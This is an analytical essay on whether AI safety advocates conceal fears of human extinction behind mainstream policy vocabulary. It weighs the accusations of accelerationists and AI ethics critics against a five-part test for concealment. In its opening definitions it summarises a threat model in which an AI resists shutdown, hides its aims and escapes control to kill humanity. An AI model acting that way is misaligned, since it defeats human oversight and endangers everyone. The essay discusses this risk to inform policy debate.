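# Do AI safety advocates hide their fear of extinction behind mainstream vocabulary? The accusations, the defences and the evidence

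## The vocabulary, the groups and what a charge of concealment must show

Some people who campaign for rules on artificial intelligence do so because they think AI could kill everyone. Since 2023 they have often argued for those rules in other terms, such as "frontier AI", "catastrophic risk" and "national security". Their opponents call this a disguise and say that lawmakers vote for a modest safety measure without learning that its backers fear human extinction and want to go much further. Many campaigners reply that, like every coalition, they argue from the concerns their members share. Others in the movement partly agree with the opponents and think a softened message is both dishonest and ineffective.

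### Four terms that people run together

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the usual argument that AI poses this risk in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that people can probably build, before very long, a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Unless its makers succeed in giving it goals that fit human values, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare. Almost any goal would give such a machine a reason to resist being switched off, to gather resources, and to hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. For example, an AI system could escape control and release an engineered disease that kills everyone.

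*Existential risk* is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. If an AI system took power permanently and people lived on under it with no means of regaining control, the harm would be existential even if nobody had died. Häggström uses the word for a takeover that extermination might follow, and many writers treat "existential" and "extinction" as synonyms. A witness who tells a committee about "existential risk" has therefore not quite said that everyone might die.

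*Catastrophic risk* means very large harm short of extinction, such as a terrorist killing several thousand people with a nerve agent made by following a chatbot's instructions. Legislators often define the term with numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition sets a minimum but no maximum, so it includes an event that kills everyone. A drafter can therefore truthfully claim that the law covers extinction, while a legislator reading the same clause pictures something like an explosion at a chemical plant.

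*Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, not to a type of harm. The harm from such a model can be of any size. If one broke into a company's network and copied its customer records, that would be a frontier AI harm, but not a catastrophic or existential one. The term is convenient because the same rule for frontier models can serve both a person who worries about hackers and a person who worries about extinction.

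### Who is arguing with whom

*Safety advocates* are people and groups who seek AI rules mainly because they fear extinction or loss of control. They include academics, think-tank staff, full-time campaigners and some employees of AI companies. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for anyone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.

*AI ethics critics* put present harms first: biased decisions, surveillance, deepfakes, the treatment of the workers who train AI systems. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, belongs here, as does the AI Now Institute in New York. Häggström repeats a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the two communities "despise each other", and thinks it exaggerated but not by as much as one would like. He traces the quarrel to a contest for attention, real or perceived, and finds that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the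 ethics camp. (He declares that his own heart is on the safety side, which is worth bearing in mind.)

*Accelerationists* want developers to build AI as fast as possible with few special rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a well-known accelerationist text, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023. Accelerationists and ethics critics disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, including how much regulation there should be, but members of both groups have accused safety advocates of hiding their purpose.

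*Effective altruism*, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. It is a main source of money and staff for AI safety. Many of its members hold some form of *longtermism*, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Critics tend to define it more strongly. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, describes longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate present concerns, so that a small change in the probability of extinction outweighs building a hospital. The paper accepts the milder claim that future people matter but objects to this arithmetic.

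A person can fear extinction without being a longtermist. Häggström notes that estimates of when AI might reach the dangerous threshold have fallen from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years, and he proposes dropping the phrase "long-term" for that reason. Someone who expects the danger within a decade can worry about it purely for the sake of people alive today. A critic who proves that an advocate conceals longtermist views has therefore not proved that she conceals a fear of extinction in the near future, or the reverse.

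*Open Philanthropy* is the largest funder of AI safety policy work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and is now called Coefficient Giving. Loi and colleagues put its spending on safety research at $336 million, by which they mean research on alignment, the technical problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. The figure covers laboratory and theoretical work and does not include lobbying.

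### How the official words changed

Two open letters drew wide press coverage in the spring of 2023. The first, in March, asked for a pause in AI development, and the second, in May, explicitly mentioned extinction. Häggström dates a surge of complaints from ethics critics to those letters.

By November the dominant term was "frontier AI". It was already in use in July, when four AI companies founded a Frontier Model Forum. The British government used it to frame November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. The signatories warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models and of difficulty controlling them, but they did not use the word "extinction". That month Britain also set up its AI Safety Institute, which GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes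 as the first publicly backed body of its kind.

"Safety" was the common official term for about a year. On 21 November 2024, the institutes and offices of nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched a joint network to advance "AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Governments began to drop the word after that.

Britain went first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to that day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.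 But Kyle also said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. By their account, the change relabelled an existing programme. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interprets the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warns that such systems carry security risks of their own.

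The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security". His target was regulation in general and he did not mention extinction, but safety advocates face the same kind of accusation, that a respectable reason hides another purpose. CAISI kept a good part of the security work. Its evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. That wording leaves little obvious room for a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*,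 saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness.

The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as the reasons. A few months later the American standards agency NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a forum of some 280 companies, universities and other bodies. The renamed consortium would still have working groups on risks and on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

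The term "frontier" fared better than "safety". In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order, now in the Federal Register, with a section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". He assigned that work to the Treasury and to security bodies including the National Security Agency.

The latest change came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* points out that the new term covers exactly the technologies that the old one covers in statute. Trump said he made the change because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* attributes the order to AI's unpopularity,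 and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

In writing on AI risk, superintelligence has a much narrower meaning. Loi and colleagues, who are critical of the concept, define it as a hypothetical system whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans across most domains. Safety advocates fear this kind of system, so a campaigner who warns an American agency about superintelligence now has to explain that she does not mean a chatbot like the one on the agency's website.

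All this mostly weakens the accusation of disguise. Ministers and presidents chose "security", "standards and innovation" and "super intelligence", and the reasons they gave had nothing to do with making extinction sound less alarming. An advocate in London who talks about "AI security" is using the term in the institute's own name, so her choice of words is weak evidence of what she believes or hides. It is still some evidence, because an official euphemism is useful to a person with something to hide, and "frontier AI" in particular reached governments from the industry and the researchers around it.

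### What would count as concealment

A charge of concealment makes a claim about a particular speaker and a particular audience, and it has five parts.

1. **Belief.** The speaker thinks that AI could well cause extinction, and this is among her real reasons for wanting the rule.
2. **Silence.** She did not tell this audience so.
3. **False impression.** What she said or left out led the audience to think something untrue, for example that her concern went no further than bioterrorism.
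4. **Intent.** She meant the audience to think it.
5. **Materiality.** Had the audience known, it would have decided differently.

Common-law courts ask similar questions in fraud cases. If the defendant merely kept quiet, they generally also require a duty to speak. Lobbyists owe lawmakers no such general duty, so the question for AI policy is about honesty, not law.

A charge of concealment must show that the speaker personally holds the belief she is accused of hiding. Many people in the field have published their beliefs, but a funder's strategy paper, for example, is evidence of what the funder thinks and only a hint about what the staff of an organisation it supports think. People also have mixed reasons. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% may favour a testing law partly for that reason and still worry more about cyberattacks, in which case she is being honest when she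 talks to a senator about cyberattacks.

Whether an advocate's silence about extinction amounts to concealment depends largely on what counts as disclosure. It is hard to accuse someone who signed a famous public statement of keeping a secret, but a state legislator's aide with forty bills to read may never have seen the list of signatories. Having published a view somewhere is strong evidence against concealment in general, but weaker evidence about what happened in a given meeting.

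Most of the disagreement is about when leaving something out becomes misleading. A biologist who testifies only about engineered viruses, because that is what the committee asked about, misleads nobody by not mentioning extinction. If a member then asks whether her support for the bill has anything to do with fears of AI takeover, and she says it doesn't when it does, she has lied. Most lobbying falls between these cases. For example, an advocate who says "my concern is bioweapons" when it is one concern of several could easily lead a listener to think it is the only one.

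Evidence of intent would have to come from documents or from people who witnessed the decisions. An internal memo advising staff to lead with bioweapons would show that somebody chose that emphasis on purpose, but the motive could be deceit or the ordinary belief that one should begin with what the listener already cares about. A memo telling staff to deny any interest in extinction would be stronger evidence of deceit.

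A lawmaker who wants AI developers to test for bioweapon risks gets what she wants from a bill that requires those tests, whatever else its author fears. The author's other beliefs are material to her if the bill does more than she realises, or if it sets up a system that its backers intend to use later for restrictions she would oppose. The second case is the *Trojan horse charge*, the claim that a modest proposal serves a larger aim its backers do not state. To support that charge, an accuser has to show something about the proposal as well as about its backers. Disclosure might also have strengthened the lawmaker's support for the bill.

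The British renaming is a small test case. The examples in the press release of February 2025 all concern people misusing AI. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, that risks might also come "from the models themselves", citing an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. So the minister took seriously a danger that the press release did not spell out, and someone who read only the press release could have come away with too narrow an idea of the institute's job. This meets the tests of belief and silence, and arguably that of a false impression. But the charge fails on intent, because Kyle told Onwurah that he would place a copy of the letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament.

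## The published accusations: accelerationists and AI ethics critics

The people who accuse safety advocates of hiding something disagree about what it is. Some say it is a fear of extinction, some a wish for profit, and some a vision of the far future that most voters would find bizarre. Evidence for one accusation does little to support another, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

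Marc Andreessen made one of the best-known accelerationist accusations in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. By 6 June 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) had reported his view that critics of AI had succumbed to a "moral panic".

He took his terms from a story that economists tell about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink ruined lives. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported it because it shut down their lawful competitors. Andreessen sorts the people who want AI rules into the same two groups, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

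1. AI is a computer program that people own and control. It has no goals of its own, so it will not decide to kill anyone.
2. The fear that it will is a moral panic, in which people inflate a possibly legitimate concern into hysteria.
3. Sincere believers (the Baptists) spread the panic, and companies that would gain from restrictions (the bootleggers) exploit it.
4. Restrictions would protect those companies from start-ups and from open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use and modify.
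5. Lawmakers who act on the panic will therefore mostly serve the bootleggers, whatever the Baptists had in mind.

Andreessen's argument depends heavily on the claim that AI has no goals, but he gives it little support. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a fellow venture capitalist complains that Andreessen psychoanalyses his opponents and says only one thing about the danger itself, which is that AI doesn't want to kill you "because it's not alive". But a program can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does when it plays to win. Andreessen's point about profiteers doesn't show whether the danger is real either. Bootleggers made money from Prohibition whether or not alcohol ruined lives, and an AI company could likewise profit from rules against a real danger.

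Neither of Andreessen's groups hides a fear of extinction. His Baptists make "extremely dramatic public statements" about AI, and his bootleggers don't share the fear. The hidden motive he alleges is self-interest, which he suspects even in people who look like Baptists, such as researchers who are "paid to be doomers" (a phrase Disconnect picked out). A salary is weak evidence of insincerity, since hospitals also pay oncologists to worry about cancer. The same suspicion would apply to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups and would gain from light regulation.

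Andreessen's later comments are harsher. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes a post in which he divides "AI doomerism" into an inner party, which he calls a Berkeley "lifestyle grift" living on "unaccountable dark money", and an outer party of young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos and helped to found the accelerationist movement e/acc, accused the doomers of building "psyop factories". Both men were reacting to a free one-month residency for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. The residency's donors may be hard to trace, but its organisers stated their fear openly, in a web address that reads as a plea not to be killed.

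### Sacks, Clark and the charge of regulatory capture

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reports that Clark wrote he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

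David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered the next day on X. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

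Sacks stated his conclusion without giving the argument for it. Presumably the argument is that Anthropic frightens the public and state legislators, who then pass rules that Anthropic knows are much harder for a start-up with six employees to bear than for a company with its lawyers and money. Its talk of danger would then be a way of getting rid of competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reads the post similarly, as a claim that the AI safety conversation is "a mere commercial tactic". He says Sacks accused Clark of "concealing" the strategy, but the word is Albergotti's own. He also calls the claim convenient for accelerationists.

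Sacks's accusation fails as a charge of hidden fear, because he was replying to an essay in which Clark openly stated his fear. Sacks has to mean either that Clark was pretending or that his sincerity doesn't matter. The second reading is more plausible, since an executive can be truly frightened and still prefer the kind of rule that hurts his rivals most. But evidence for that has to come from the rules, and Sacks's post doesn't name one that Anthropic supported and that burdened smaller firms more than Anthropic.

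The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held a slightly different view in some. In the essay, he had asked AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement against what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He committed the company to "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", as quoted by Market Briefs. Fortune (2025) noted that he used Vice President JD Vance's own words against Sacks, which is a fair example of an advocate choosing language for his audience. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though his defence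 carries less weight because his firm, Greylock, has invested in the company.

### Ng and the testing of messages

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI investment fund, comes closer to alleging that campaigners hide their real reasons. In a letter to his readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), he says he respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI.

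He cites a large study by a British group that tried out several alarming messages. By his account, the warning about human extinction largely failed, and warnings about AI in warfare and damage to the environment did better. Job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. He expects a flood of such messages and says that it has already begun. His argument can be set down in five steps:

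1. Campaign groups test messages to learn which ones turn people against AI.
2. The extinction message performs badly, and messages about war, the environment, jobs and children perform well.
3. The groups therefore switch to the messages that work.
4. People who choose arguments by their effect tend to give one-sided accounts, and one-sided accounts lead to bad laws.
5. So the public should ask whether a group's position is consistent, or whether it is promoting whatever concern will sway people at that moment.

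Ng supports the fourth step with a historical comparison. He says oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear power, which led to millions of early deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. If the history is right, it shows that exaggerated fear can do great harm. But it says little about the motives of AI campaigners, because oil companies were selling a rival product and a charity that fears extinction usually isn't. The comparison better fits the big AI companies, which Ng also accuses of calling AI dangerous to block free open-source competitors.

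The third step is the weak point. Ng names no organisation that used to warn of extinction and now talks about data centres' water use without having cared about water before. All kinds of political campaigns test their messages, and a campaigner with several worries can honestly begin with the one that interests her listener. Still, Ng's test of consistency is sensible, and anybody can apply it. If a group opposed data centres in 2026 on environmental grounds, one could check whether it would drop its objection to a data centre that ran entirely on clean power. A group that really objected to the AI would need another reason to oppose it.

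### From a sponsor's beliefs to a bill's purpose

Other accelerationists did accuse the people behind SB 1047 of legislating out of a fear of extinction. The 2024 California bill would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, co-sponsored it.

A piece in the accelerationist newsletter From the New World calls the Center an extremist organisation that believes AI research is likely to lead to human extinction. It says the bill is "consequently" designed to harm AI research itself instead of focusing on malicious use. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* makes a similar argument about open-source AI. It predicts that the bill would slowly kill off frontier open-source models. It presents this as unsurprising, on the grounds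 that the Center drafted the bill "in all but name" and many effective altruists regard open-source AI as a threat to every living thing.

Both writers reason that the Center believes AI may kill everyone, that people who believe this want to stop AI research or lock it away, and that a bill the Center helped to write must therefore do the same. They are right about the Center's belief, which was public, since the Center had organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction. But their conclusion about the bill does not follow, and one has to read the bill to find out what it would require. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might want a global ban, but she might also want developers to test their models and write down the results, because that is all she expects to get or because she thinks it would help.

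Scott Aaronson offers the accelerationists a better argument. In *In Support of SB 1047* (Aaronson), he says that the only charitable explanation he can find for many technology leaders' opposition is that they see the bill as a "stalking horse". On this view, the bill's contents hardly matter. Opponents object to the precedent, because once legislators accept that people worried about AI catastrophes deserve a say in policy, those people will keep asking for more until they have destroyed the industry.

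Aaronson replies that one could use the same slippery-slope argument against any AI regulation. That is true, but the worry is reasonable when some of a bill's backers want to go further and have publicly asked for a pause.

Another piece in From the New World, *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, suggests an explanation that involves no deceit. It takes the economist Garett Jones's idea of "spaghetti assimilation", in which immigrants and locals change each other's culture, and applies it to effective altruists in politics. It says that during the fight over SB 1047 the movement's original science-fiction logic was absorbed into a mix of cultures, and that the effective altruists who came out of the fight were different from those who went in. If this is right, some advocates talk differently because their allies and opponents changed what they think about.

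### Torres and the marketing of longtermism

Among the critics of the safety movement who put present harms first, Émile P. Torres makes the most explicit charge of concealment. Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, wrote about the publicity for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, and advised readers and politicians to be sceptical of how longtermists present themselves. The argument has four parts:

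1. Longtermists hope for a future in which people radically enhance themselves, colonise space and create enormous numbers of "digital people", conscious beings who live inside computer simulations.
2. Most of the public would find this bizarre and off-putting.
3. Leaders of the movement know that, and they choose their words and topics to avoid putting people off.
4. So their public statements are an unreliable guide to what they believe.

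Torres has real evidence for the third part. In a 2019 discussion on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, MacAskill considered two definitions of "longtermism". The weaker was particular concern with ensuring that the long run goes well, and the stronger was the view that long-run outcomes should concern people most. He was more sympathetic to the stronger claim and thought it "probably right", but he recommended the weaker definition, partly because it appeals to the wider public, including policymakers and business leaders. He added that the movement would achieve most of what it wanted if the public accepted the weaker claim.

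MacAskill, a leading figure, acknowledged that he chose a milder definition partly for its appeal. This does not show that he told anyone anything false. A person who thinks the future matters most also thinks that it matters, and MacAskill explained his reasoning on a public website. But a policymaker who has seen only the milder definition could easily underestimate how much he would ask her to give up for the future.

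The evidence about digital people is thinner. MacAskill and his colleague Hilary Greaves wrote in 2021 that the Milky Way could hold some 10⁴⁵ of them, yet his book for general readers says almost nothing about them. When a Reddit user asked whether the book discussed digital minds, MacAskill replied that he had really wanted to include them but ran out of space, and he linked to a paper on the topic. Torres guesses that he was actually afraid of sounding "too crazy-weird". That may be right, but someone trying to hide a subject doesn't usually direct people to a paper about it.

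Torres thinks that longtermists advertise the fear of extinction and keep quiet about the utopia, which is close to the opposite of what the opponents of SB 1047 allege. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century is about one in six. Torres suspects that he picked the odds of Russian roulette because they are memorable, and because they are high enough to attract money and low enough to leave people some hope. This too is conjecture. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives a different account of the movement's "brand management", in which the public failed to notice the fear of AI.

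### Gebru, TESCREAL and the question of posthuman successors

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, made a different criticism. In a November 2022 essay for Wired, she argued that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous brand of "AI safety". In her view, rich donors had drawn researchers and students towards speculative dangers and helped finance the companies racing to build the supposedly dangerous machines. Her complaint is about where the money goes and whom it harms, so it would apply even if the donors had been fully open about their motives.

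In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that hope to improve or surpass humanity through technology. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and ideas, that the ideas descend in part from twentieth-century eugenics, and that people who hold them started the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human mind can do. They also object that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything, and would prefer that engineers build systems with defined tasks.

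Gebru and Torres think doomers and accelerationists have much more in common than they admit. Both expect superintelligence to decide humanity's fate, and both would like to build it if it could be made to go well. Salon (2024), by contrast, describes the two sides as opposites. In its account, doomers expect unsafe AGI to kill everybody, while accelerationists expect AGI to cure diseases and bring about utopia by default. Prospect sees the same division behind the struggle on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the directors briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

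A bundle of this kind is useful to historians of ideas, but it is poor evidence of what an individual believes. Plenty of people fear AI and don't want to upload their minds to a computer, and plenty of effective altruists care mostly about malaria. Showing that a particular lobbyist is hiding transhumanist hopes requires evidence about her, not about the thinkers who influenced the people who trained her.

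Torres also claims that some people in these circles would welcome a successor to humanity. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres says that humanity's "potential", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and other longtermists understand it, includes "replacing humanity with a superior 'posthuman' species". On this view, an existential risk is anything that would destroy that potential, so a believer might not count it as an existential catastrophe if posthumans replaced all ordinary humans and flourished.

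This is a serious point about the word "existential", but it is separate from whether anyone hides a fear of extinction. A person can fear a machine that kills everyone and also look forward to descendants who are no longer quite human. A senator who hears her say she wants to "protect humanity" might want to know what she includes in humanity. The senator's staff could easily find Bostrom's answer, since he has written about the subject for over twenty years. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* quotes a 2002 paper in which he calls for a better understanding of the transition to a "posthuman" society.

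Longtermists reply that Torres misrepresents them. MacAskill has spoken of critics "attacking a straw man". Others say Torres quotes selectively, and point to a line in which Bostrom says that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. Bostrom was describing what follows for standard utilitarians, and Torres left that out. The reply is fair about the Bostrom quotation, but it doesn't apply to MacAskill's post about the definition of longtermism, which Torres quotes at length, including the reasons MacAskill gives.

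### AlgorithmWatch and the appearance of neutrality

Loi and colleagues make a more careful argument in the 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch, criticising a way of thinking rather than accusing people of lying. They say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to what they call an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy to prevent it sounds politically neutral. But in the longtermist calculations that the paper rejects, concerns such as dignity and justice are outweighed because they are hard to quantify.

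Loi and colleagues then explain why this might suit AI companies. Suppose a company worries publicly about superintelligence. If the machine can be controlled, the company's profits are safe. If it can't, everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. Either way, the worry costs the company nothing soon, whereas a rule against biased hiring software would cost it money next year. They add that staff are another channel of influence, citing a technology fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has also warned that talk of existential danger steers lawmakers away from present risks, a claim that experiments can test.

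The argument about profits holds only while the worry leads to no binding rules. If a legislature responded by limiting the size of the models a company may train, the company would soon lose money. Loi and colleagues found some evidence of actual priorities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements from August 2025, which included more openings for work on speculative scenarios than for work on effects on society. They approved of the two companies' emphasis on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. They call their review a qualitative inspection, and a few weeks of vacancies are weak evidence of a company's motives.

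Their deeper claim is that a longtermist cannot treat present harms as comparable in importance to extinction without giving up the calculation her view depends on. If that is true, an advocate who assures a committee that she cares equally about bias and extinction is misleading it, perhaps without realising it. But the claim applies only to people who do the calculation in its extreme form, not to an advocate who fears for people alive today.

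### Where "Trojan horse" came from

The earliest dated use of "Trojan horse" in this debate appears to be the subtitle of the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), "An Ethical Trojan Horse". Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who work on AI and equality at the Council, a New York ethics institute, published it on 29 September 2022. They asked readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might wipe out humanity later. He fears that governments will regulate the present harms, so he funds thinkers who worry about the distant ones, and the public comes to believe that somebody is dealing with the larger threat.

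In Kaspersen and Wallach's version of the Trojan horse accusation, the fear of extinction hides commercial interests. People who now call a bioweapons bill a Trojan horse for the fear of extinction have reversed the original meaning. Kaspersen and Wallach had "no doubt" that philosophers like MacAskill mean well, and they did not claim that a United Nations report which used longtermist language was meant to serve business. But they believed that developers and investors *hope* to make the public relaxed about present harms. Their evidence is that institutes studying the existential risks of AI get much of their money from the billionaires who are developing it. This is suspicious, but a billionaire who was frightened by his own product might fund the same institutes.

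An effective altruist replied on the EA Forum in *Carnegie Council misunderstands longtermism*. The writer had never heard an effective altruist argue for disregarding contemporary problems, and denied that longtermism requires people to commit everything to a single cause. The reply addresses the complaint about neglect but largely leaves the one about billionaires unanswered.

Later writers used the phrase "Trojan horse" for different accusations. Quillette mentions it as a description of effective altruism as a whole. During the fight over SB 1047, opponents called the bill a Trojan horse for regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, found this funny because, as he recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill.

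"Doomer in disguise" has no such history. It is a convenient description of the charge, but Andreessen, Sacks, Ng and Torres don't use it in the texts above. The borrowing of vocabulary may even have gone the other way. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most of the people who feared extinction originally called themselves advocates of "AI safety", and groups with smaller concerns then took over the name. If so, some of those who fear extinction are using an old label that other people have since made respectable.

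### Do safety advocates hurt AI companies or help them?

Opponents of SB 1047 said its backers wanted to cripple AI development. Kaspersen, Wallach and Loi say talk about the distant future helps AI companies escape regulation. At first sight, these accusations contradict each other.

Part of the conflict disappears when the companies are considered separately. A rule that made it risky to release open-source models would hurt the people who build them and help a company that sells access to a closed model. Ng and Sacks both worry about this, and to that extent they agree with the ethics critics that fear benefits the largest firms. In Andreessen's story, an advocate can also want one thing and bring about another, as the Baptists did, so an accusation about a law's aims and one about its effects can both be true.

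Accelerationists think the fear of extinction leads to rules that cost the biggest companies money, while Loi and colleagues think it mostly spares those companies. SB 1047 is some evidence for the accelerationists' view. Aaronson points out that the bill included a $100 million threshold so that it would apply only to big players such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and three of those four opposed it. They would have had little reason to oppose it if such rules cost them nothing. According to Alexander, Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version but supported the bill after legislators took its suggestions into account. Elon Musk's company X.AI also supported it. Since the companies were divided, the bill doesn't look like a plot by the whole industry, though this doesn't rule out Sacks's suspicions of Anthropic in particular.

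The camps also want opposite remedies. Ng supports a federal law that would override state limits on AI development, while AlgorithmWatch wants more regulation, focused on rights and present harms. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) argues that the feud between doomers and ethicists holds AI governance back, and that both would do better to advance their shared policy interests. If this is right, the accelerationists gain from the ethics critics' accusations as well as from their own.

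### The accusations under the five tests

To establish concealment, an accuser has to show that the accused held a belief, stayed silent about it and intentionally left a false impression, and that the belief was material. The accusers allege different secrets, so the table applies these tests to the secret each one alleges. "Evidence" means that the accuser offers some, however weak, and "assumption" means that the argument depends on the point but the accuser doesn't defend it.

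| Accuser | Alleged secret | Belief or motive | Silence | False impression | Intent | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Self-interest | Evidence, from salaries | Assumption | Assertion that campaigners pose as selfless | Assumption | Argument that rules protect big firms |
| Sacks | A plan for regulatory capture | Assertion | Assumption | Assumption | Assertion | Assertion that start-ups suffer |
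| Ng | The real reason for opposing AI | Assumption | Evidence, from message tests | Argument about one-sided claims | Evidence, from message tests | Argument that bad laws follow |
| From the New World | A wish to stop AI research | Evidence, from the sponsor's known views | Assumption | Assumption | Inference from belief | Argument that research suffers |
| Torres | A posthuman, digital future | Evidence, from publications | Evidence, from a popular book | Evidence, from the choice of definition | Evidence on the definition, a guess on the book | Argument that the public would object |
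| Kaspersen and Wallach | Investors' commercial interests | Evidence, from funding | Assumption | Argument | Assertion about investors, denial about philosophers | Argument that present harms go unregulated |
| Loi and colleagues | None; a bias in the method | Argument | No claim | Argument about false neutrality | No claim | Argument that present harms lose out |

Most of these accusations are weakest on the charge that advocates conceal their beliefs. Accusers usually prove what an advocate believes by quoting her public statements, which also show that she did not keep the belief secret. Torres partly answers this by arguing that longtermists say one thing on a forum for insiders and another in a book for the general public. A legislator's aide is much more likely to have seen the book.

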